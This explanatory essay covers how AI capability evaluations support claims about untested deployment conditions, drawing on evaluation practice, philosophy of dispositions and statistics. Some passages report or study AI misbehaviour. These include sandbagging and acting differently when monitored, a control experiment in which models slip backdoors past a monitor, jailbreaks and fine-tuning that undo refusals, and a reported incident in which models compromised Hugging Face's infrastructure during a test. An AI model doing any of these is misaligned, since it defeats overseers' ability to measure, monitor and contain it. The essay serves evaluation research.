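# How capability evaluations support claims about what AI models would do under untested conditions

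## Capability evaluations and the claims drawn from them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and they focus most on skills that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The scores measure how the model performed in the test, but the company wants to know how it would perform in deployment, meaning use outside tests by the public or the company's own staff. A developer's claim that a model could not carry out a serious cyberattack is therefore a prediction about untested conditions, and it needs more support than a test score.

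### The thing under test

Most of these models are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Each contains a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. An evaluation tests more than the weights, because weights do nothing on their own and the same weights can pass or fail a task depending on the setup they run in.

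What a model does depends partly on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions from the developer that the user never sees. It also depends on chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent answers to identical inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems. The same prompt can lead to a working attack on one run and a failed one on the next, so testers often give a model several attempts at each task. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, also affects what the model can do. With a scaffold, a model can run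 a command on a computer, read the output and try something else. A model set up this way is usually called an agent.

A model's safeguards also affect what users can get it to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A person who wants help attacking a network will presumably get further with Mythos, though the weights are identical. The sentence "the model cannot do this" doesn't specify which prompt, tools and number of attempts it covers, or whether the safeguards were on.

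### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety document published with three new models, includes a benchmark of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored 55.5%. Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

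Agent tasks are closer to the real activity. Testers give the model tools and a goal in a simulated environment, then count how often it reaches the goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Red-teamers can follow up a promising lead, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But the model may still have problems they did not find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites earlier work in which red teams often missed bugs, especially when they had little access or few resources. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises stop as soon as harmful text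 appears, so they do not test whether anyone could use it.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it:

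$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

If 8% of novices complete a task unaided and 40% complete it with the model, the ratio $U$ is 5. If nobody can complete the task unaided, the unaided success rate $H$ is zero and $U$ goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign in itself, because the model has enabled people to do something harmful that they could not do without it.

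### From a score to a claim about risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, breaks the reasoning into four steps. It illustrates them with an experiment on backdoors (hidden ways into a piece of software) that an AI coding assistant might plant.

1. Specify a risk measure, a quantity that stands for the harm. In the experiment this depends on the number of backdoors the model inserts into a company's code over the whole deployment.
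2. Construct a proxy task, a safe or simplified task that stands in for the dangerous one. The researchers set programming problems in which the model tries to slip backdoors past a monitoring system.
3. Elicit performance, which means bringing out the best the model can give, by prompting, tools or further training. A red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to deployment. The researchers estimate, erring on the side of caution, how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

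The result should be an upper bound, a number that the model will not exceed on the risk measure in that deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests of behaviour can give only lower bounds. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that, but when a model fails, there is no principled way to tell whether it would have succeeded with a better prompt or scaffold. Redwood Research's scheme avoids this objection only because it derives the upper bound from the scores together with assumptions, which are introduced at each step.

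The risk measure has to cover the ways the harm could happen. Any route of attack that nobody thought of is missing from the measure and from every test built on it. Somebody also has to decide how high a score is too high. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud describes an attempt to set danger levels for combinations of skills, such as a certain level of hacking skill combined with certain levels of planning and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The team found that it could not defend the resulting arguments and, after months of revision, turned to different tests.

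The proxy task has to track the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the first would also fail the second. Small choices in the set-up can break this link. In Duvenaud's example, a model tries to make a person believe something false. This is very easy if the person doesn't much care about the subject and may be very hard if the person is an expert, and it is unclear which of them a real attack would have to fool. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first requiring that a proxy predict results on similar tasks with, for example, an $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. That threshold seems low for a claim about catastrophe, and even a proxy that meets it has not been checked against the dangerous task itself.

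The proxy must also work as a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists a clearly specified target and a stable testing environment as basic requirements. These requirements are easy to miss. When OpenAI revised its tests of whether models can speed up AI research, it found that an older test included problems that could not be solved under the test conditions, so failing them was no evidence about the model.

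Testers have to elicit at least as much from the model as anyone will later. Redwood Research distinguishes two cases. In the first, the testers stand in for human misusers, so they need at least as much labour and skill as those misusers would have. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it represents. In the second, the testers try to reproduce how the model itself will behave in deployment. Real inputs might trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not, or the model might have deliberately held back during the test. This second case is much harder to bound, because nobody has an example of the untested behaviour to compare with.

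Extrapolation assumes that the deployment will resemble the one the testers expected for as long as the claim is meant to hold. Redwood Research limits its analysis to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and proposes that developers rerun the tests as conditions change. That is feasible while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer would have to anticipate every improvement that other researchers might make to the tools around the model, and can no longer withdraw the model.

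### An invented example

Suppose a developer prepares 50 network-intrusion exercises. In each one, the model starts outside a small simulated network and has to reach a file on a protected machine. The developer gives it ten attempts at each exercise, and it fails all 500. From this clean result, the developer concludes that the model would not enable an unskilled person to break into a company's network.

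The conclusion may well be true. But there are four gaps between it and the observation.

1. The trials are few. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would, more often than not, fail all 500, and a popular model gets far more than 500 chances. Duvenaud's team worked with hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year-long deployment.
2. The elicitation may have been poor. Another scaffold, or some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), might have turned some of the failures into successes.
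3. The exercises differ from real break-ins, and some real break-ins may be easier than any of the 50. The direction of the difference matters. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that the simulated networks it used on GPT-5.6 Sol were simpler and smaller than real ones, which weakens the inference from success in the simulation to success outside it. For a failure, the same fact would strengthen the inference. But real networks are not uniformly harder than exercises. Some company somewhere has left the default password on a server.
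4. The situation is different. The model worked alone, and the conclusion is about a person working with the model. Even an unskilled person can notice that the model is going round in circles, or phone the company's help desk and ask for a password. The model might also behave differently once the signs of a test are gone.

The developer could avoid all four gaps by claiming only that, with this scaffold and these prompts, the model completed none of these exercises in 500 attempts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes a category for this kind of safety claim, the absence of a concerning capability "under a stated evaluation regime". The evaluation supports this narrower claim, but the claim is not much use to somebody deciding whether to release the model.

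OpenAI's safety framework has a top level for cyber skills, called Critical. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. To rule this out for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI set the model to work on several widely used, hardened software projects with a large computing budget. The model found credible leads but produced no working exploit of critical severity, and OpenAI placed it below Critical. OpenAI extended the finding to the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, because they do worse on proxies such as hacking puzzles. But OpenAI also describes its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities" and says that more prompting, fine-tuning or different scaffolds could bring out more. A lower bound cannot by itself show that a model lacks a capability, so the argument also needs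 some reason to think that the tests came close to the most the model can do.

### Why testers do not simply try the real thing

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon or break into a stranger's network to see whether a model helps. Even simulations can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal benchmark test. For the evaluation, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests. This is sensible when the aim is to measure the most a model can do, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

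Large studies with human participants are also expensive, and they can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using data from older studies to estimate new models' uplift from their benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would cost much less but would add one more extrapolation.

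Evaluators also cannot test a model under conditions that do not exist yet, such as use with tools released months after the evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart point out that later scaffolds and training methods can make a model succeed at tasks it used to fail.

### Who relies on these claims

Developers are among those who rely on claims drawn from capability evaluations. In their published safety frameworks, many commit to particular safeguards if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. When a developer finds that a model falls below the threshold, it is therefore also deciding to go without those safeguards. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework allows release outside the company only after an acceptable assessment against its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case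 on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) on a series of explicit claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", though the report lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require these frameworks. The paper criticizes companies for setting their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and for often checking them with internal tests whose results are hard for outsiders to verify.

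A company can also decline to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make weapons. OpenAI also declined to make such a claim about Astra, a model still in development in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills in the model and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra reaches the Critical level.

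## What it means to say that a model can do something, or tends to

OpenAI concluded that Astra has Critical cyber skills and that GPT-5.6 Sol does not. People who test models often make such claims but seldom define "can" or "cannot". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, drawing on a long debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something. They start with a test procedure so simple that its faults are easy to see.

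1. Choose a way of testing for the ability and write one query, meaning one problem for the model to solve.
2. Fix the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the settings of the software around the model.
3. Run the model on the query.
4. If it succeeds, conclude that it has the ability. If it fails, conclude that it does not.

### What goes wrong with a single test

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed. To show that he has the ability, he needs to be right about a range of vases. Harding and Sharadin also describe a machine version of the lucky guesser, a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough runs, UNIFORM would produce any answer that a real language model could produce, including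 a working cyberattack, but nobody would say that it knows how to carry out a cyberattack.

Now suppose Kevin gets the vase wrong. He may still be an expert who was distracted or working in bad light. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a person's mind equips them to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A language model's performance can also fall short of its competence for many reasons. Models do better on many tasks when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks them to write out their reasoning before answering. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers improved a model's results significantly just by changing how the software cut the text into tokens.

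We can fix both problems by saying that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox" analysis and think most machine learning researchers use it. Because one such set of conditions is enough, saying that a model cannot do X means that no such set exists. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's point that tests of behaviour give only lower bounds on what a model can do.

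They reject the orthodox analysis because a model can be reliably right by coincidence. Kevin could judge every vase in the test correctly and still be unable to recognize forgeries. He might remember the vases and their labels from an earlier viewing. Or he might call every battered vase a forgery, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

The corresponding example for a model is a prompt that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs the correct answer, 57, without adding the numbers. This is a problem for the orthodox analysis because it lets the tester choose the background conditions, including a prompt that gives away the answer.

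Real evaluations have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when the researchers wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer. In another case, GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

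How much coincidence matters depends on the claim. Somebody who wants to break into one network doesn't care whether the model worked out the attack or recalled it from a web page. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower notion of deployment-specific ability. For example, Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sells only vases he has memorised. But a developer who wants to predict untested cases needs to know whether the model memorised the attack, because a memorised attack on one program is poor evidence that the model could attack another.

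### When a model counts as trying

Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have analysed human ability with a conditional: a person can do X if they would do it were they to try. Harding and Sharadin add a condition of this kind to the orthodox analysis. On their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, the model succeeds in doing X.

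They call the first half of that conditional "trying" for convenience, but it doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions. For language models, they turn it into a two-part test of behaviour, and an output counts as an attempt at X only if it passes both parts.

1. The model's output changes when a tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to X.
2. The output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to X.

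In the question "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and a model that is adding will now output 58. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is irrelevant, and the output should still be 57. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first part because it outputs 57 whatever the numbers are. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 might happen to output 57, but it fails the second part because an irrelevant rewording would probably produce a different number. A model that adds badly can still pass both parts, because an attempt does not have to succeed.

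Testers therefore run many queries under several sets of background conditions, use a test they chose in advance to discard every output that was not an attempt, and calculate the success rate among the rest. In the earlier invented example, a developer's model failed to break into simulated networks in 500 runs. If the transcripts show that in 480 of those runs the model declined or wrote general advice about network security, the developer has only 20 failed attempts as evidence. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims about ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

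They discuss several limits of the behavioural test. For some tasks, such as translation, almost every change to the input is relevant because it changes the correct output. Two different activities could also produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and then no behavioural test could tell them apart. The test works best for short questions with short answers. It is much less clear what would count as an irrelevant change to a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and they leave open what the right test would be for systems built around language models.

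A dangerous ability can matter even if the model doesn't succeed reliably. If a model finds a working attack once in every hundred real attempts, an attacker who can check whether the attack worked can run the model again each time it fails. Harding and Sharadin accept that how reliable a model must be depends on the ability. For some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

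Harding and Sharadin's account handles ordinary refusals well. Developers often teach a model to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's outputs and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This training changes the model relatively little, a little more fine-tuning can undo it, and users can get around it with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). So it is natural to think, as Harding and Sharadin do, that the model keeps most of its harmful abilities and just tries to use them less often.

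A model that refused perfectly would be harder to classify. No prompt could get it to try, so it seems wrong to say it has the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they borrow a definition from work on human abilities, under which a person can do X if some action is practically available to them and they would typically do X if they tried that action. For a language model, they suggest measuring an action's availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry it out. A model that refused perfectly would give those outputs almost no probability, so it would lack the ability under this definition.

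### A definition by fine-tuning

Many machine learning researchers would instead ask what the perfect refuser would do after a little more training. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, an essay on whether models could hide their abilities from people who can check the results, imagines a computer that its owner does not know how to hack. A blue banana can appear on the screen only if somebody has hacked the computer. The essay asks whether the owner could train a capable but unwilling model to make the banana appear. It deliberately does not define "capable" precisely.

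In the discussion below the essay, one reader proposed a more exact definition: a model is capable of X if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, at most 1,000 or so, that demonstrate how to do X. The people who write the examples should know how to do the task, but should not tailor them closely to this particular model. The examples can also be hypothetical. The owner of the blue-banana computer has no demonstrations of the hack, so the definition refers to what would happen if someone supplied them. Saying that a model is capable of X is therefore still a claim about untested conditions, and not everyone can test it.

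This definition avoids the question of what it means for a model to try, and it makes models that refuse easy to classify. According to *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk on models that deliberately hold back, fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples can make a refusing model comply, even when the model resists many kinds of prompt. Under the fine-tuning definition, such a model was capable all along. The definition depends on a distinction the talk makes between training that teaches a model something new and training that changes what the model is trying to do, because the small training set is supposed to do only the second.

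The limit of 1,000 examples enforces this only roughly. It can credit a model with an ability it lacked before the training, or miss one it already had. Another comment under the essay describes a hypothetical model with a secret passphrase that it outputs only when doing so is to its advantage. Training on a thousand examples containing the passphrase would make almost any model output it, so the definition would also credit a model that had never encountered the passphrase before. A model might also need a much larger training set before a skill it already has becomes visible. Suppose it succeeds half the time after \$1,000 worth of fine-tuning and 95% of the time after \$1 million worth. The extra training may have uncovered more of the old skill or taught a new one, and the success rates alone do not show which.

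The proposal also makes an exception for models that might be able to influence how training changes them. When such a model is well described as having goals, it counts as capable of X if it would do X whenever X served those goals. This is very close to the conditional analysis, but it refers to the model's goals instead of to what the model tries to do.

Harding and Sharadin consider a fine-tuned model a new model, so they do not define ability by fine-tuning. But they accept that success after a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original model. They also suggest that the amount of computation required could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. So they and those who define ability by fine-tuning would often run the same experiment and disagree mainly about how to interpret the result.

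The definition of capability used in a safety claim should probably depend on who will have what kind of access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a developer who releases the weights needs to know what the model could do after that. If users can only type prompts into a website, a definition that includes fine-tuning overstates what they can get the model to do.

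### Finks, masks and models that refuse

To say that a model can do something, or tends to, is to say what it would do in a given situation. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it isn't breaking, because it would probably break if somebody struck it hard enough.

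C. B. Martin showed that many philosophers were wrong to treat this sort of conditional as a definition, on which a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. His counterexamples involve what he called finks. A fink responds to the triggering condition by removing whatever makes the object react, before the object has had time to react. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the example of a piece of wood whose owner stands next to it with water and will douse it as soon as a flame comes near. The wood is flammable now, even though it would not burn if exposed to a flame.

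Martin's example was a machine attached to an electrical wire. When a conductor touches the live wire, the machine makes the wire go dead, so "it would conduct if touched" is false of the wire even though it is live. The machine can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live at the first touch, so the same conditional is true of a wire that is not live. An object can therefore have a disposition without the conditional being true, and vice versa.

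In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) describes a disposition of the first kind as one that "would straight away vanish if put to the test". His repair is to imagine that the object keeps whatever the fink would take away. In slightly simplified form, an object $x$ is disposed to respond to a stimulus $s$ with a response $r$ if and only if $x$ has some intrinsic property $B$ (one that belongs to the object itself, not its surroundings) such that, if $x$ underwent $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ together would cause $r$. Together, $s$ and $B$ must also be the complete cause of $r$, as far as the object's own properties go. For a glass, $B$ is something about its molecular structure.

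Lewis illustrates the repair with a sorcerer who would make a particular glass unbreakable the instant anything hit it. The glass is otherwise identical to the others from its production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. His definition gives that result because the glass would break if it were struck and kept its structure.

Lewis's definition does not handle another kind of counterexample. If a fragile glass is wrapped in thick packing material and dropped, it keeps its structure the whole time but does not break, because the packing absorbs the shock. Philosophers call the packing a mask or an antidote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that Lewis's definition restores the property that a fink would have removed, but a mask removes nothing. Lewis thought the issue might be only how we choose to describe the disposition.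 We can say that the glass is disposed to break when struck and that the packing masks this, or that it is disposed to break when struck without packing.

Martin and Lewis were not writing about AI, but Harding and Sharadin make the connection for one case, a content filter that sits outside the model and catches every harmful output before the user sees it. They say the model keeps its general ability and the filter masks that ability, and in a footnote they compare the model to a vase in bubble wrap. They don't describe refusal training in these terms, and applying the comparison to it takes more care.

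The weights stay fixed while a model runs, so a dangerous request does not remove whatever in them could have produced a dangerous answer. A refusal is therefore not a fink in the strict sense, though an online service that responded to such requests by swapping in a weaker model would be closer to one. Refusal training looks more like packing, in that the knowledge remains but something keeps the request from leading to the answer. If so, Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the refusing model already keeps its knowledge when a user makes the request and still doesn't answer.

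But packing is outside the glass, whereas refusal training changes the model's weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can contain a fink or mask for its own dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Handfield think it can't. On their view, an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass is not fragile if it also has a built-in property that protects it when struck. Clarke, Fara and several others reject this view. Lewis allowed that the same glass could be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, as long as one of the two dispositions was finkish.

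A developer can avoid taking sides by stating the conditions in full. For example, the developer can ask separately whether a model is disposed to explain how to make a weapon when a user asks plainly, in response to a jailbreak, or after fine-tuning on ten examples, and the answers may differ. Choi similarly holds that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. The dispute about built-in masks then affects only the unqualified claim that "the model has this ability", and a release decision does not require that claim.

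Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, also fits the pattern of a built-in mask, but here the sign that a test is under way triggers the mask. The conditional "if we tested it, it would fail" is then true, but it gives no reason to expect the model to fail anywhere else.

### Which system the claim is about

A set of weights and a product that contains them have different dispositions. Voudouris and colleagues list several things that people call "the model": the bare trained network, the network together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and safety filters, the same system in conversation with users, and the full product with search tools and fact-checkers. They complain that test scores often mix these up. A filter can stop a product from producing harmful text even though the network inside can still produce it. They add that a fragile glass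 in a protective box can still break if somebody shakes the box hard enough, so it is worth knowing about the network as well as the product around it.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, that is, with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count the software that cuts text into tokens and the method for picking the next token from the scores as background conditions. They justify this with what they call the "fixed point" perspective, on which it makes sense to treat a feature of the set-up as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same across all their evaluations, and as a background condition if they vary it.

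Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a model but have different safeguards. If evaluators test the model with both sets, the safeguards are background conditions, and a result obtained with the strong safeguards describes the model under one of those conditions. If a company only ever tests its model with a filter switched on, the filter becomes part of what is being tested, and the company learns about the model with its filter but rather little about the weights.

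Harding and Sharadin regard this as largely a matter of convention, to be settled by what is useful. Their rule is awkward for safety claims because it depends on what the evaluators chose to vary. A rule based on what an attacker could change would be more useful. Ordinary users of a website can change only their prompts, so a claim about misuse by them can include the filter. A thief who copies the weights would not have the filter, so a claim about theft has to cover the model without it. A company that runs the model internally with fewer restrictions also needs a claim about that set-up.

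Sometimes the system includes a person. Harding and Sharadin treat "the model can do X" and "a user can do X with the model" as separate claims, and point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with a model that could not write it on its own. Human uplift studies test the second kind of claim. Voudouris and colleagues are wary of reading the results of these studies as facts about the model, because the results also depend on the size of the team, its motivation and what it knows about jailbreaks. That seems right, but somebody who is worried about misuse usually wants to know what people and the model can do together, and a developer can make claims about that as long as it says which people it means.

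### Task demands and incentives

Once a developer has settled which system the claim is about, the dispositional view leads to a way of measuring it. Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as a conditional probability:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct answer to a sum, and $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that affect whether the behaviour occurs, such as the number of digits in the sum. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the properties of the system that combine with the situation to produce the outcome. Nobody observes these properties directly. The letter $p$ means probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour, given this situation and this system. To measure the disposition, testers keep the system the same, vary $\pi$, and record how the probability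 changes. They don't need to know how the system works internally.

The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several features. In Voudouris and colleagues' arithmetic example, testers vary the number of steps in a calculation, the length of the numbers and how complicated the carrying is. The success rate might fall gently as the numbers get longer but collapse beyond a certain number of steps. A single score on a mathematics benchmark would hide these patterns by averaging over them.

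In their example, nobody has invented the thermometer, and someone tries to measure the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in some tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. The person records whether the liquid in each tube passes a mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each hand's owner flinches. If 5 of the 8 answers are yes, they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. That number would tend to rise with hotter tea, but it depends on which objects were available and gives no basis for predictions about anything hotter than the tea.

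For the same reason, testers have to define $\pi$ before they look at the model's results. If "difficult tasks" just means "tasks that models fail", then models fail difficult tasks by definition. With an independent measure of difficulty, testers can hope to extend the curve to tasks they cannot run. But Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of which features belong in $\pi$ for language models. If the chance of a successful attack depends heavily on whether the prompt contains a certain kind of hint, and nobody varied the hints, the measured curve would be accurate for the tests but could be badly wrong elsewhere.

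They divide the features in $\pi$ into task demands, which make the behaviour easier or harder to carry out, and incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to do it. Capabilities are dispositions that vary with task demands, and propensities are dispositions that vary with incentives. For a cyberattack, the demands might include how many weaknesses the attacker has to combine and how novel they are. Their example of a propensity is giving advice that the developer has disallowed, where the incentives are how well the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. Extra urgency may make the model more likely to write the advice without changing how hard the advice is to write.

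### Whether capabilities and propensities separate cleanly

Voudouris and colleagues call the two families conceptually independent, and as definitions they are. A test result, though, normally reflects both. If a success requires an attempt, then:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose a model completes an intrusion exercise in 2% of its runs. That score alone doesn't show whether the model tries every time and usually fails, or tries in 5% of runs and succeeds in 40% of those. In the second case, a jailbreak that made it try every time might raise its score to 40%. Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction between attempting a task and succeeding at it to sort prompting methods. In their view, solved examples in the prompt partly serve to get the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step raises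 its chance of success when it does attempt it.

Some features of a situation also seem to belong to both families. A very long task is harder, and a model may also be more inclined to give up on it or cut corners. A sign of monitoring changes the incentives only for a model that can notice the sign and work out what it implies. Harding and Sharadin consider a fix for perfect refusers that brings propensity into the definition of capability, because it makes a model's ability depend on how probable it is that the model will act.

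Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish the two by the shape of the curve. More capability never hurts, so they use a standard model from the theory of mental testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In this formula $\theta$ is a single number, the system's level of capability. The difficulty of the task is $b$, and $a$ sets how sharply success rises as $\theta$ passes $b$. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the chance of success is one half. With a propensity, by contrast, a system can have too much as well as too little. One of their questions offers \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, or a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at \$15. A very cautious system takes the \$10, a reckless one goes for the \$500, and only a system somewhere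 between them chooses well. They therefore give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and let $\theta$ stand for the level of the propensity:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The factor $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that no amount of the propensity is too much, the last factor goes to 1 and the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

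This is mathematically neat, but it makes the shape of the curve a doubtful way to tell capabilities from propensities. A tendency to plant backdoors in a company's code can never be too weak, so its curve would rise or fall in one direction only, as a capability's does. Yet it is the sort of thing people mean by a dangerous propensity, and the distinction between demands and incentives correctly classifies it as one.

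To measure propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had to keep differences in capability from affecting the results. They wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect an inclination rather than a lack of skill, with about 250 questions for each of four traits: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They then used instructions of graded strength to push twelve models in each direction, and most models shifted as instructed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits. The approach can separate propensity from capability because the behaviours it tests are easy to carry out. A serious cyberattack is inherently difficult, so a test of a model's propensity to carry one out cannot exclude capability in the same way.

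Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict success on ordinary benchmarks, such as university and law school admission tests. They trained one predictor on the capabilities that each question demands and another on capabilities and propensities together. They measured accuracy as the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, adding propensities raised this by 0.019 on average, with an improvement for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. Propensities therefore added a little information on exam questions, and the researchers expect them to matter more when models act as agents over long periods.

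Even with easy questions, the separation was incomplete. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, was still reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge when the instructions pushed it to. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it was resisting the instructions or lacked the capability to follow them.

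## How much a count of successes and failures can show

The evidence for a claim about a dangerous capability is usually a list of test runs in which the model either did the dangerous thing or didn't. If the testers can reproduce even one success, the model can do the dangerous thing under those conditions, however often it fails elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failures put no upper bound on what the model can do. But if the model fails in every run, the result does put an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs under the test conditions.

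### The highest rate that fits a clean result

Suppose that a model shows the behaviour with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of seeing nothing in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced so clean a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

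$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound $p_{\max}$ is about 5.8%. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower. It also does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 5.8%, because that probability also depends on what was plausible before the test.

For large $n$, $p_{\max}$ is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is well known in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that a trial without complications does not show that the risk is zero.

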